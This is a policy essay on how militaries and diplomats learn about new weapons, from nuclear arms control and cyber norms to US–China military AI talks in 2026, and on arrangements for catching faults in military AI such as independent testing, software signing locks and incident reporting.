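Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Sullivan and Kreps mostly discuss software for analysis and targeting, which a headquarters can adopt without reorganising the units it commands. Steckler mostly discusses drones, which need factories, operators, spare parts and new tactics. The ordinary account of how technology spreads therefore fits drones fairly well. It fits targeting software less well, because a company that rushes out a faulty product usually faces lawsuits or loses customers, and a targeting staff does not.

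Sullivan and Steckler agree more about learning than about speed. Secrecy can hide the errors of software that spreads quickly, and officers in the Shadow programme kept reporting success with equipment that was spreading slowly and working badly. Faster adoption would give the military more experience, but the military would learn from that experience only if the people who see the failures can report them to someone with the authority to act.

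## How uneven learning at home affects agreements between rival states

Poor reporting inside a government also limits the agreements it can make with a rival. Diplomats usually negotiate limits on a weapon, but the people who operate it have to follow them. A lasting agreement therefore depends on the diplomats and armed forces of both states. These groups can learn different lessons about the weapon, but the lessons have to be compatible. For example, one state may accept a ban on testing because it fears fallout, and the other because it has already run the tests it wanted.

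The table shows what tends to happen when the two states' diplomats agree or disagree with each other, and when their armed forces do.

| | The two militaries agree | The two militaries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The diplomats agree | Both sides sign and comply, as with the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Both sides sign, but at least one military carries on. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded a secret weapons programme |
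| The diplomats disagree | The services may keep a practical arrangement going. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting to prevent incidents at sea after relations collapsed in 1979 | No agreement, as with the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy |

The slowest group sets the pace. As an illustration, suppose that each group is equally likely to accept the need for an agreement at any point in the next T years, and that the groups learn independently. The average wait until all n groups have accepted it is:

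T × n / (n + 1)

If T is 20, one group takes ten years on average, but the average wait for all four groups is 16 years. If the diplomats on both sides agreed from the start, the average wait would fall only to about 13 years. Real groups influence one another, and a leader can overrule a slow one, but the slow group will still operate the weapons afterwards.

### Learning separately, then agreeing

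Nye argues that Washington and Moscow came to share several beliefs about nuclear weapons before they cooperated on them. Soviet leaders rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. After that, each side learned on its own from tests and calculations. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader and learned the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" until 1985, decades after their countries began acting on that belief.

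Both governments also separately came to fear accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and the cost of the arms race. Nye says more than two decades passed before these beliefs led to formal cooperation. That timing fits the limits on the two arsenals better than it fits the hotline and the test ban, both from 1963.

Nye thinks the order of the main agreements is instructive. The test ban came first, when each side could easily detect a test in the atmosphere and governments could treat the ban largely as an environmental measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restricted third parties, and the two countries did not limit their own long-range forces until 1972. Nye explains the order by how far each agreement benefited both sides, but each agreement also required the two militaries to give up more than the last. The test ban left them free to test underground,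 and the American Joint Chiefs supported it only after Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the ban.

### The strategic arms talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led an American delegation that included a general representing the Joint Chiefs. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation, and its senior military officer was General Nikolai Ogarkov of the General Staff.

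The Americans spoke openly about Soviet weapons they knew about from satellites. Soviet officers complained that civilians in their own delegation were hearing military secrets. Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and told him there was no need to discuss such matters in front of Soviet civilians. The Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over forces that their own military did not want them to know about.

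Contact with the Americans also educated Soviet officers. Nye writes that Soviet commanders had little understanding of Congress or of how it would affect nuclear issues, and that arms talks helped to produce a more sophisticated generation of younger leaders. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled in his memoir that his former chief, the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, hoped such contact would turn Soviet soldiers into "something more than just martinets".

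Soviet views on missile defence changed between 1967 and 1972. At a summit in June 1967 Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, told Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that building defences against missiles would drive both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin angrily replied that defensive weapons saved lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The talks deserve only part of the credit, because Soviet scientists had been making McNamara's argument at home, and Henry Kissinger settled important terms with the Soviet ambassador without either delegation's knowledge.

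The 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers and limited missile defences, which both militaries were coming to doubt. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, which both militaries still wanted to increase. The American military was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, the Soviet military wanted to catch up, and both arsenals kept growing.

### Norms for cyber operations

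Diplomats have made steady progress on norms for cyber operations at the United Nations, while hackers working for the same governments have mostly carried on as before. In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. These include not damaging another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and helping when another state asks. Foreign ministries led this work for all three countries.

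On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on every member to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the attack.

The next group of experts broke up in 2017 without a report, largely because its members disagreed about how the law of war applies. Two groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 governments agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum. None of this added penalties or a way to check compliance. Cyber Command had meanwhile adopted persistent engagement. In 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years. The norm concerns damage, so hidden access that nobody has used arguably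 does not breach it. That may have made the wording easier for diplomats to accept, since it did not require their own agencies to give up access they already had.

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but the decline had begun more than a year before the agreement, during Xi's campaign to tighten control of the armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. Much of the hacking had moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, which was not bound by what the military had learned or been told.

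Nye had advised governments to start by cooperating against criminals and terrorists, as the nuclear powers had started by cooperating on third parties. Later events give this advice some support. In January 2022, after appeals from Washington, Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that extorted money from companies by locking their computers. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation ended.

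### Declarations and summits on military AI

The State Department, working with the Pentagon, launched the Political Declaration, the main American statement of principles on military AI, in February 2023. It is not binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The revised version of November 2023 dropped this request.

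The United States launched the declaration at the first of three international summits on responsible military AI. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries ran that summit together, and both ministries were also involved when South Korea hosted the second. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Countries endorsing its text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
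| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the texts. China stopped endorsing them in Seoul, where the text included human control over nuclear weapons, yet Xi accepted a similar point two months later. China may object less to the principle than to a forum that American allies run. The United States stopped endorsing the texts after a change of president, so its missing endorsement in Spain is poor evidence that American officers or diplomats had learned anything new about the technology.

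### From nuclear weapons to "any military decisions"

The talks between the United States and China on AI started without their militaries. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva. The list of participants in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) includes the Chinese foreign, science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign-affairs office, but no defence body from either side. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) describes contacts between the two countries' generals as a separate track.

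On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary repeated the point, Dawn reported, and the United States Institute of Peace noted that China had never made such a statement before. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi had the authority to commit the armed forces.

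The commitment covers only the last step in a long process. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 roundtable identified eight ways of using AI in nuclear forces, including early warning, planning, and advice to the president. A human could make the final decision based on a false warning from software. The participants also said that policymakers often do not know enough about current models to write precise rules, and that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in a crisis.

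In September 2026 the Treasury Department took the lead in AI talks with China. Before Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue and a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents. The United States announced both, using the administration's term "superintelligence" for AI, while China's account was vaguer. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls these confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misunderstandings, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement. The article also says that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries that spring.

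Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

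One of Bessent's two phrases covers any military decision, and the other covers only major actions. The broader phrase goes further than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not require a person in every decision, and further than the limit on such weapons that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. If Trump did promise what Bessent described, someone has to reconcile the promise with Pentagon policy. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

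### Geneva

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It works by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing treaty negotiations at the previous review conference. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, and China supported new law only on using the weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

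The General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, has gone further. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), it voted 166 to 3 in December 2024, with Russia against, to hold consultations on the subject. The resolution did not start treaty negotiations, mainly because the United States and a few others objected.

The experts in Geneva made more progress than this history suggests. On 4 September 2026 they adopted a final report by consensus, their chair told the United Nations (2026). More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed doing so at the November conference.

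On the first day Russia held up the conference by objecting to its agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, agreeing to spend two years developing rules that may or may not be binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the compromise a "significant achievement". Campaigners pointed out that most countries already supported work on a treaty.

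The American positions in Geneva and Shenzhen do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can oppose a treaty and still want humans to stay in control, but they seem to reflect different priorities. Bessent wanted an understanding with China, while the delegation in Geneva was protecting the freedom to develop weapons that Hegseth had made a priority.

The table shows who led each set of talks and whether the armed forces took part.

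| Talks | United States | Rival | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT, 1969–72 | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Soviet Foreign Ministry | Senior officers in both delegations |
| UN cyber norms | State Department | Russian and Chinese foreign ministries | No leading role |
| AI talks, May 2024 | White House and State Department | Chinese Foreign Ministry | No defence body named |
| AI talks, autumn 2026 | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng | No defence body named |
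| Autonomous weapons, Geneva | State Department | Russian and Chinese foreign ministries | Defence officials often join as advisers |

### Should officers be at the table?

Nye concluded from SALT that the military should be involved in international contacts, and in 2011 he applied this advice to Chinese officers and cyber security. One argument for involving officers is that leaders need accurate facts in a crisis. In an Atlantic Council article, Jason Healey imagined leaders who look guiltier after a cyber incident because they cannot get good answers from their own departments and will not admit this to a rival. Healey's colleague Banning Garrett thought this had happened in China in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. Healey credited Washington, London and Moscow with better links between technical experts and political leaders.

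SALT is limited evidence for the advice, because there are no similar talks without the officers to compare it with. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea adds some support. The two navies negotiated it and met each year to review it, and it outlasted the détente that had made it possible, probably in part because the officers at those meetings were responsible for the ships.

Contacts between officers are also easily interrupted. China suspended high-level military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. Xi's purges may also remove officers who have spent years learning how Americans think, and the military may lose what they learned.

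The main objection to Nye's advice is that officers who join the talks may gain a veto. The United States did not join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, largely because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep mines in Korea. The consensus rule in Geneva increases this risk, since one defence ministry that controls its government's position can block an agreement that every other country supports. Governments can avoid this by negotiating elsewhere, as they did over landmines, but the states with the most weapons may then stay out.

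However, officers still have influence when they are left out of the talks. American treaties need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators ask the Joint Chiefs for their views. When there is no treaty to ratify, officers can carry on as before, as hackers did after 2015. Military advice is most useful on whether forces can carry out a proposed rule and how a breach could be detected. The decision to accept the rule belongs to political leaders, who may have to make concessions to win military support, as Kennedy did by allowing underground tests to continue.

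The case for including military officers is stronger for the planned US-China channel on AI incidents than it was for SALT, because the channel would not restrict any weapon and so gives officers little to veto. If a drone's software fails near a Chinese ship, the Treasury will not know what happened until the Pentagon tells it. The centres that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 to reduce nuclear risks linked the State Department directly to the Soviet Ministry of Defence. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not identify who would staff the AI channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

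## Arrangements for governing military AI, tested against the record

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents resembles the nuclear risk centres of 1987. Many other proposals for governing AI also borrow from nuclear history, though scholars disagree about whether such proposals should.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. They cover the first attempts to control nuclear technology in the 1940s, military strategy, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that many uses of the comparison do not depend on the two technologies being similar, although critics usually object that they are too different. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and some revive ambitious ideas that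 governments once took seriously, such as international control. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

This is a good reason to read nuclear history, but the review cannot show that the lessons are correct, because Hatz included only works that already used the comparison and there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

One argument against governing AI like nuclear weapons is that companies, not governments, build the leading models. Plummer (2025), in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, calls the US government a "taker" of the technology, not a "maker". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that bomb makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can get, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium,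 and smugglers have reportedly taken many of them to China. AI also keeps changing, and its military value depends on how well the current model performs, while even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. The article therefore favours governing AI through the bodies that already regulate aircraft, medicines and weapons testing.

Most of this argument is about keeping a technology away from other countries. It is much weaker against lessons about how a government manages its own agencies, because an officer who hides a mistake to protect a career will do so whether the mistake involves a missile or a computer program. Cyber operations provide some evidence for this. Like AI, they involve private ownership, easy copying and constant change, yet American agencies still drew different lessons from them and fought over control. This test is only partly independent, since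 many of the same organisations took part both times.

The lessons that carry over best are therefore about organisations. People measure what their work has taught them to measure, operators conceal errors that could cost them their jobs, and an overseer who lacks knowledge has little control. Lessons that depend on the weapon carry over poorly. Inspectors can count missiles in silos but not copies of a program, and decades without a nuclear accident are no guide to the safety of software that changes every few months. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that states adopted the nuclear rules they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones, and agencies are likely to do the same.

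### One lead organisation

When John Hamre asked in 1997 who was in charge of protecting the Pentagon's networks, nobody could tell him. Naming a lead organisation solves that problem, and Hegseth did so for military AI in 2026 by making Emil Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead on AI risks across the government. It focuses mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than on whether military systems such as drones work.

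A lead organisation needs more than a title to be effective. The Atomic Energy Commission was legally responsible for the bombs but knew too little about the war plans to influence them. Special Operations Command has done better with its own budget and the power to buy equipment. Michael's office has one advantage that the Commission lacked, which is that it can order other parts of the Pentagon to hand over data.

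The main danger is that one group's view of the technology becomes everyone's. Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official, asks who at the Pentagon will decide what "trustworthy" AI means. Engineers would probably emphasise technical security, such as protecting training data from tampering. Operators would want tools that are easy to use and reliable in battle. Lawyers and policy staff would want systems that people can explain and control, and that work with allies' forces. Plummer thinks the Pentagon may need all three. A lead organisation decides which comes first, and if it chooses badly, every service inherits the mistake. That organisation is also likely to hold much of the evidence that it was wrong.

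### Deliberate duplication

Running more than one system limits the damage from any single mistake. The Pentagon applied this idea when it signed contracts with four AI companies. Wills (2024), a naval specialist, makes a broader case for rivalry in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years*. He credits competition between the services for the best weapons of the Cold War and contrasts them with the F-111, which officials tried to make the Navy fly from carriers although the Navy did not want it.

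The missile rivalries support Wills's argument only where the rivals tried different things, as the Navy did with Polaris. Buying four language models that companies trained in similar ways would be more like the rivalry between Thor and Jupiter, two similar missiles.

AI does allow a kind of duplication that was impossible with missiles, because two models can examine the same picture. If each mislabels 5% of vehicles and their errors are independent, one model will be right 95% of the time when the other is wrong, so comparing them will alert the operator to nearly all of the mistakes. But if half of each model's errors come from the same poor training images, the models will make those errors together, and comparing them will expose slightly less than half of the mistakes. Buyers who want this protection need to know what data each company used, and companies may be reluctant to tell them.

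Duplication also fails when nobody compares the results, which is already a danger with the services' separate command systems. Every additional model needs testing.

### A tester independent of the buyer

People whose careers depend on delivering a weapon have an incentive to believe it is ready. Separating the tester from the buyer is meant to correct for that. Several of the works on civil regulation that Hatz reviewed call for a single outside overseer with its own technical experts. Some would let private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body runs the tests that matter most for safety. Another proposal copies modern nuclear regulation, in which operators must show that a risk is below a set limit, so the regulator does not have to prove the danger. Egan and colleagues also want officials to plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary agreements with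 AI companies prove inadequate.

The Pentagon's independent testing office still depends on the defense secretary, as Hegseth showed when he cut its staff in 2025. Congress could make such cuts harder by setting a minimum staff size in law. This would ensure that the office had people to advise the secretary, though the secretary could still ignore their advice.

Independent testers can also measure the wrong things. A separate office that judged nuclear weapons only by blast would still have missed the damage from fire. An independent tester of military AI might carefully measure how often a model identifies a tank but never how often tired staff accept its wrong answers. The best protection is to let lawyers and operators add questions to the test plan before testing starts.

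### Rules fixed in advance, with technical locks

Some decisions come too fast for anyone to ask permission, so leaders can decide beforehand who may do what, and engineers can build some of those limits into the weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting both set such limits in advance, but neither includes a built-in lock. Hatz discusses a study by Ding (2024) of whether countries could share "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Ding found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets.

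A lock on a nuclear weapon works only if operators use it properly, and Bruce Blair's account of the Minuteman codes suggests that they may not. Military AI adds two difficulties. Somebody may be able to copy a model without its restrictions, whereas a lock on a bomb stays with the bomb. Companies, rather than government laboratories, set the limits in commercial models, as the Anthropic dispute showed.

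A more practical lock might control versions of the software. Suppose a drone will run a targeting program only if it carries a digital signature from the test office, and the signature expires after 30 days. If testers find a fault, they can stop renewing the signature. The drone can work for up to 30 days without a connection, such as when an enemy is jamming its radio, but a faulty version can keep running for just as long. A shorter limit would remove bad software sooner but leave more units with useless weapons when they lose contact. This is the always/never dilemma again, though engineers can choose a different limit for each weapon.

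The arrangement fails if senior officials can waive it whenever it is inconvenient. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can already set aside testing rules that are not required by statute.

### Shared incident reports and postings across agencies

An agency can learn from another's accident only if it hears about it. Egan and colleagues recommend a formal process for reviewing and learning from AI incidents, and stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Deciding early is sensible because people involved in an accident have an interest in calling it minor. For military AI, the charter that GAO recommended for the Pentagon's AI council would help sustain this kind of information sharing.

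A form and a database would not be enough, because operators may hide incidents, as they did at Malmstrom. People also need to know someone in the other organisation well enough to understand a report and believe it. Posting staff to other organisations is one way to build that knowledge, and the United States has tried it on a large scale.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 reorganised the Pentagon over its leaders' objections. Among other changes, it rewarded officers for joint duty, a post outside their own service, such as on a combatant command's staff. Locher (2001), in *Has It Worked?*, reports that naval officers of the mid-1980s considered joint duty the "kiss of death" for a career. The head of Central Command told Congress that nobody had volunteered for any of the thousand posts on his staff. The act required officers to complete a joint posting before becoming a general or admiral,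 unless they received a waiver. It also expected the services to promote officers with joint duty at least as often as comparable officers without it.

GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) measured the results. For the last three rows of the table, it grouped officers by service, year and the rank they were competing for, then counted how many groups met the promotion goal.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
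| New generals and admirals with joint experience | 51% (1995) | 80% (1999) |
| Goals met for officers on the Joint Staff | 63% (1988–94) | 92% (1995–2001) |
| Goals met for specialists in joint work | 50% (1988–94) | 74% (1995–2001) |
| Goals met for officers in other joint posts | 50% (1988–94) | 71% (1995–2001) |

The Navy seems to have started sending better officers to joint duty. Kovach (1996), in *An Analysis of Naval Officers Serving on Joint Duty*, compared officers who earned credit for joint duty before and after October 1989 and found that the later group had significantly better performance reports. Surface-ship officers with earlier joint duty were less likely than others to become commanders, while those with later joint duty were more likely to. Better officers tend to win promotion anyway, so this does not prove that joint duty helped them, but it suggests that the Navy had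 stopped using these posts for people it could spare.

Some resistance lasted much longer. In 2001 one in four new generals and admirals still got the rank through a waiver. Qualified specialists filled only 41% of the 808 most important joint posts. From 1988 to 2001 the Navy never met the goal for promoting officers from other joint posts to captain.

The requirement also had drawbacks. Wills notes that officers now have less time to lead units in their own service. According to Air Force Times, Hamre told senators that the Pentagon kept its headquarters too large because it needed enough joint posts for everyone seeking promotion.

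This evidence shows that promotion rules can change who takes a posting, but not that the officers brought useful lessons home. Locher, who worked on the law as a Senate staff member, judged its operational reforms very successful, but the act also gave commanders more authority, so the effect of joint duty is hard to isolate. A similar rule for military AI might require programme managers to spend a year with the testers, or with another service's AI unit, before promotion. The experience of the 1986 law suggests that such a rule would need to be in law, and that some services would seek exceptions for a decade.

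### Leaders who hear every agency

Reports between agencies do little good if they never reach the person making the decision. The political scientist Tyler Jost, who helped measure how hawkish presidential advisers were, studied this problem across many governments in *Bureaucracies at War*. He calculates that since 1945 states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. He asks whether the rules connecting a leader to the diplomats, soldiers and spies explain some of these failures.

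Jost compiled data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and sorted their institutions into types:

- **Integrated.** Agencies can reach the leader and can see and challenge one another's information.
- **Siloed.** Each agency reports to the leader, but the agencies share little with one another.
- **Fragmented.** The leader decides largely without the agencies, which then have little reason to collect good information.

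A fourth type, dictatorial, is rare. Countries with integrated institutions were less likely to start crises in which they failed to achieve their aims. According to Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, institution type predicted these results better than whether the country was a democracy.

Two decisions by Mao Zedong illustrate the difference. In 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, might invade the mainland. The foreign ministry suspected that Washington was not behind the plan and asked American diplomats in Warsaw. Kennedy approved a clear reply, and Mao avoided a war. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had cut Mao off from most of his officials. He had Chinese troops ambush Soviet forces on the border, expecting Moscow to back down, but it responded with more force and veiled nuclear threats. In ChinaTalk's interview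 *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says that Soviet records give no sign that Moscow was planning an attack before the ambush.

Democratic leaders also shut officials out. Lyndon Johnson moved decisions about Vietnam from the National Security Council to small Tuesday lunches because he feared leaks. War games had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up, and several officials had serious doubts, but Johnson heard little of this before he escalated the war. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader, so the arrangement that gives a leader the best information can also be the one that most endangers the leader's career.

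Mastro reasonably objects that officials often lack reliable information themselves, that leaders tend to fit what they hear to what they already believe, and that it is unclear which type of institution works fastest in a crisis. Secure leaders may also be more willing to let agencies argue, in which case some of the better results may come from the leaders being secure rather than from the arguing.

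Even a well-integrated council can also overlook matters that few of its members know about. Jost treats Eisenhower's National Security Council as a model of integration and credits it with handling the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 well. Yet Eisenhower also approved the first joint nuclear war plan. His council could debate a crisis because each department had something to contribute, but few civilians knew what was in the plan. Similarly, a president's advisers could thoroughly debate whether to strike Iran without anyone mentioning how the targeting software had performed.

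For AI, Egan and colleagues propose a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, which would report regularly to Congress. Congress has already required a steering committee within the Pentagon. Either body could fail by seeking a text that everyone accepts. Before 1986 each service could in effect veto the Joint Chiefs' advice, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, called the resulting advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". The 1986 act made the chairman the principal adviser and let him give advice without the other chiefs' agreement. Locher gave the improvement an A, but Wills objects that presidents now hear a narrower range of views. A committee can avoid both diluted advice and a narrow range of views by recording disagreements and sending them to the leader.

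### One faulty model under all six

Suppose an Army brigade holds an exercise in the desert, and a targeting model labels eight of the 40 covered water trucks as missile launchers. The staff recognize their own trucks, correct the labels by hand and finish the exercise. The Marine Corps uses the same model, and so does a regional command that is choosing real targets. Without a special arrangement, the Marines may first learn of the fault when it affects them.

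The table gives the likely result if the Pentagon relied on each arrangement alone.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the fault, and when | Who can stop the model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One lead organisation | The lead office, in the Army's next monthly report, if the Army includes it | The lead office, for every service at once |
| Deliberate duplication | The brigade, within seconds, if a second model labels the trucks correctly | Each user, by switching to the other model, once they know |
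| Independent tester | The testers, before the exercise, if they thought to try covered trucks | The defense secretary, on the testers' advice |
| Rules and locks | Only the brigade | Whoever signs the software, within 30 days of hearing about it |
| Shared reports and postings | Every user, within days, if the brigade files a report | Each commander, for that command only |
| Leaders who hear every agency | Senior officials, at their next meeting, if some agency raises it | The defense secretary or the president |

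Incident reports would spread news of a fault quickly, but the people who receive them may be unable to stop others from using the model. A lock can stop the model everywhere but does not alert anyone to a fault, so the two arrangements work much better together, especially if the testers who sign the software also receive the reports. A Marine officer posted to the brigade could do the same job by telephone that afternoon.

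Stopping the model everywhere might also be a mistake. The fault may occur only in deserts, and the regional command may be working in a jungle where the model does better than tired analysts. The person who can switch it off needs to hear from that command first, which is a reason to combine a lock with some version of the sixth arrangement.

### What each arrangement costs, and the case for speed

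Some of these arrangements conflict. A single lead organisation can impose one standard, but that weakens the protection of having different systems. Sharing information about incidents widely helps every user but also gives spies more to steal. SLDinfo's *The US National Security System* (2012) reports that case studies often found a trade-off between acting quickly and using the expertise of every agency. This trade-off is serious in a crisis but much less so when the Pentagon is choosing which model to buy, because that takes weeks or months anyway.

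The hardest choice is between speed and independent testing. People who want faster adoption can cite the same history as those who want more checks. The Air Force's attachment to bombers delayed its long-range missiles, and slow adoption of safer warheads left older, more dangerous ones on alert for years. Tests also cannot reproduce a war, as the Switchblade drone's trouble with jamming in Ukraine showed, and a model's maker may have replaced it by the time it is approved after a year of testing.

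They can add that rivals will not wait. Plummer warns that if the Pentagon uses AI only to improve what it already does, an opponent that reorganises its forces around AI could surprise it. Egan and colleagues, who favour more preparation for AI risks, concede that most early rules will rest more on projections than on solid evidence. If the new system is better than the old one, more people will die with each month of delay.

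An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a new targeting model has a 90% chance of being sound and saving ten lives a month compared with the old method. It also has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would lose 50 lives a month until somebody found it and withdrew the model. A three-month test would find the flaw. Waiting for the test would give up an expected 0.9 × 10 × 3 = 27 lives. Using the model at once would lose an expected 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives for each month that the flaw went unnoticed. Immediate use is therefore better only if people would find the flaw within about five months.

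If the test took one month instead of three, waiting would lead to only nine deaths, and immediate use would be better only if people found the flaw in less than two months. More testers can shorten a test, so cutting their number increases the deaths from waiting and makes the argument for skipping the test look stronger than it would with more testers.

Testing can also encourage risk-taking. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Similarly, a commander who knows that an AI system has passed a test may check its targets less carefully.

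People who want speed have the strongest reason to want good incident reports, because their case depends on finding flaws quickly. The Pentagon's AI council recently went without meeting for longer than the five months in the example.
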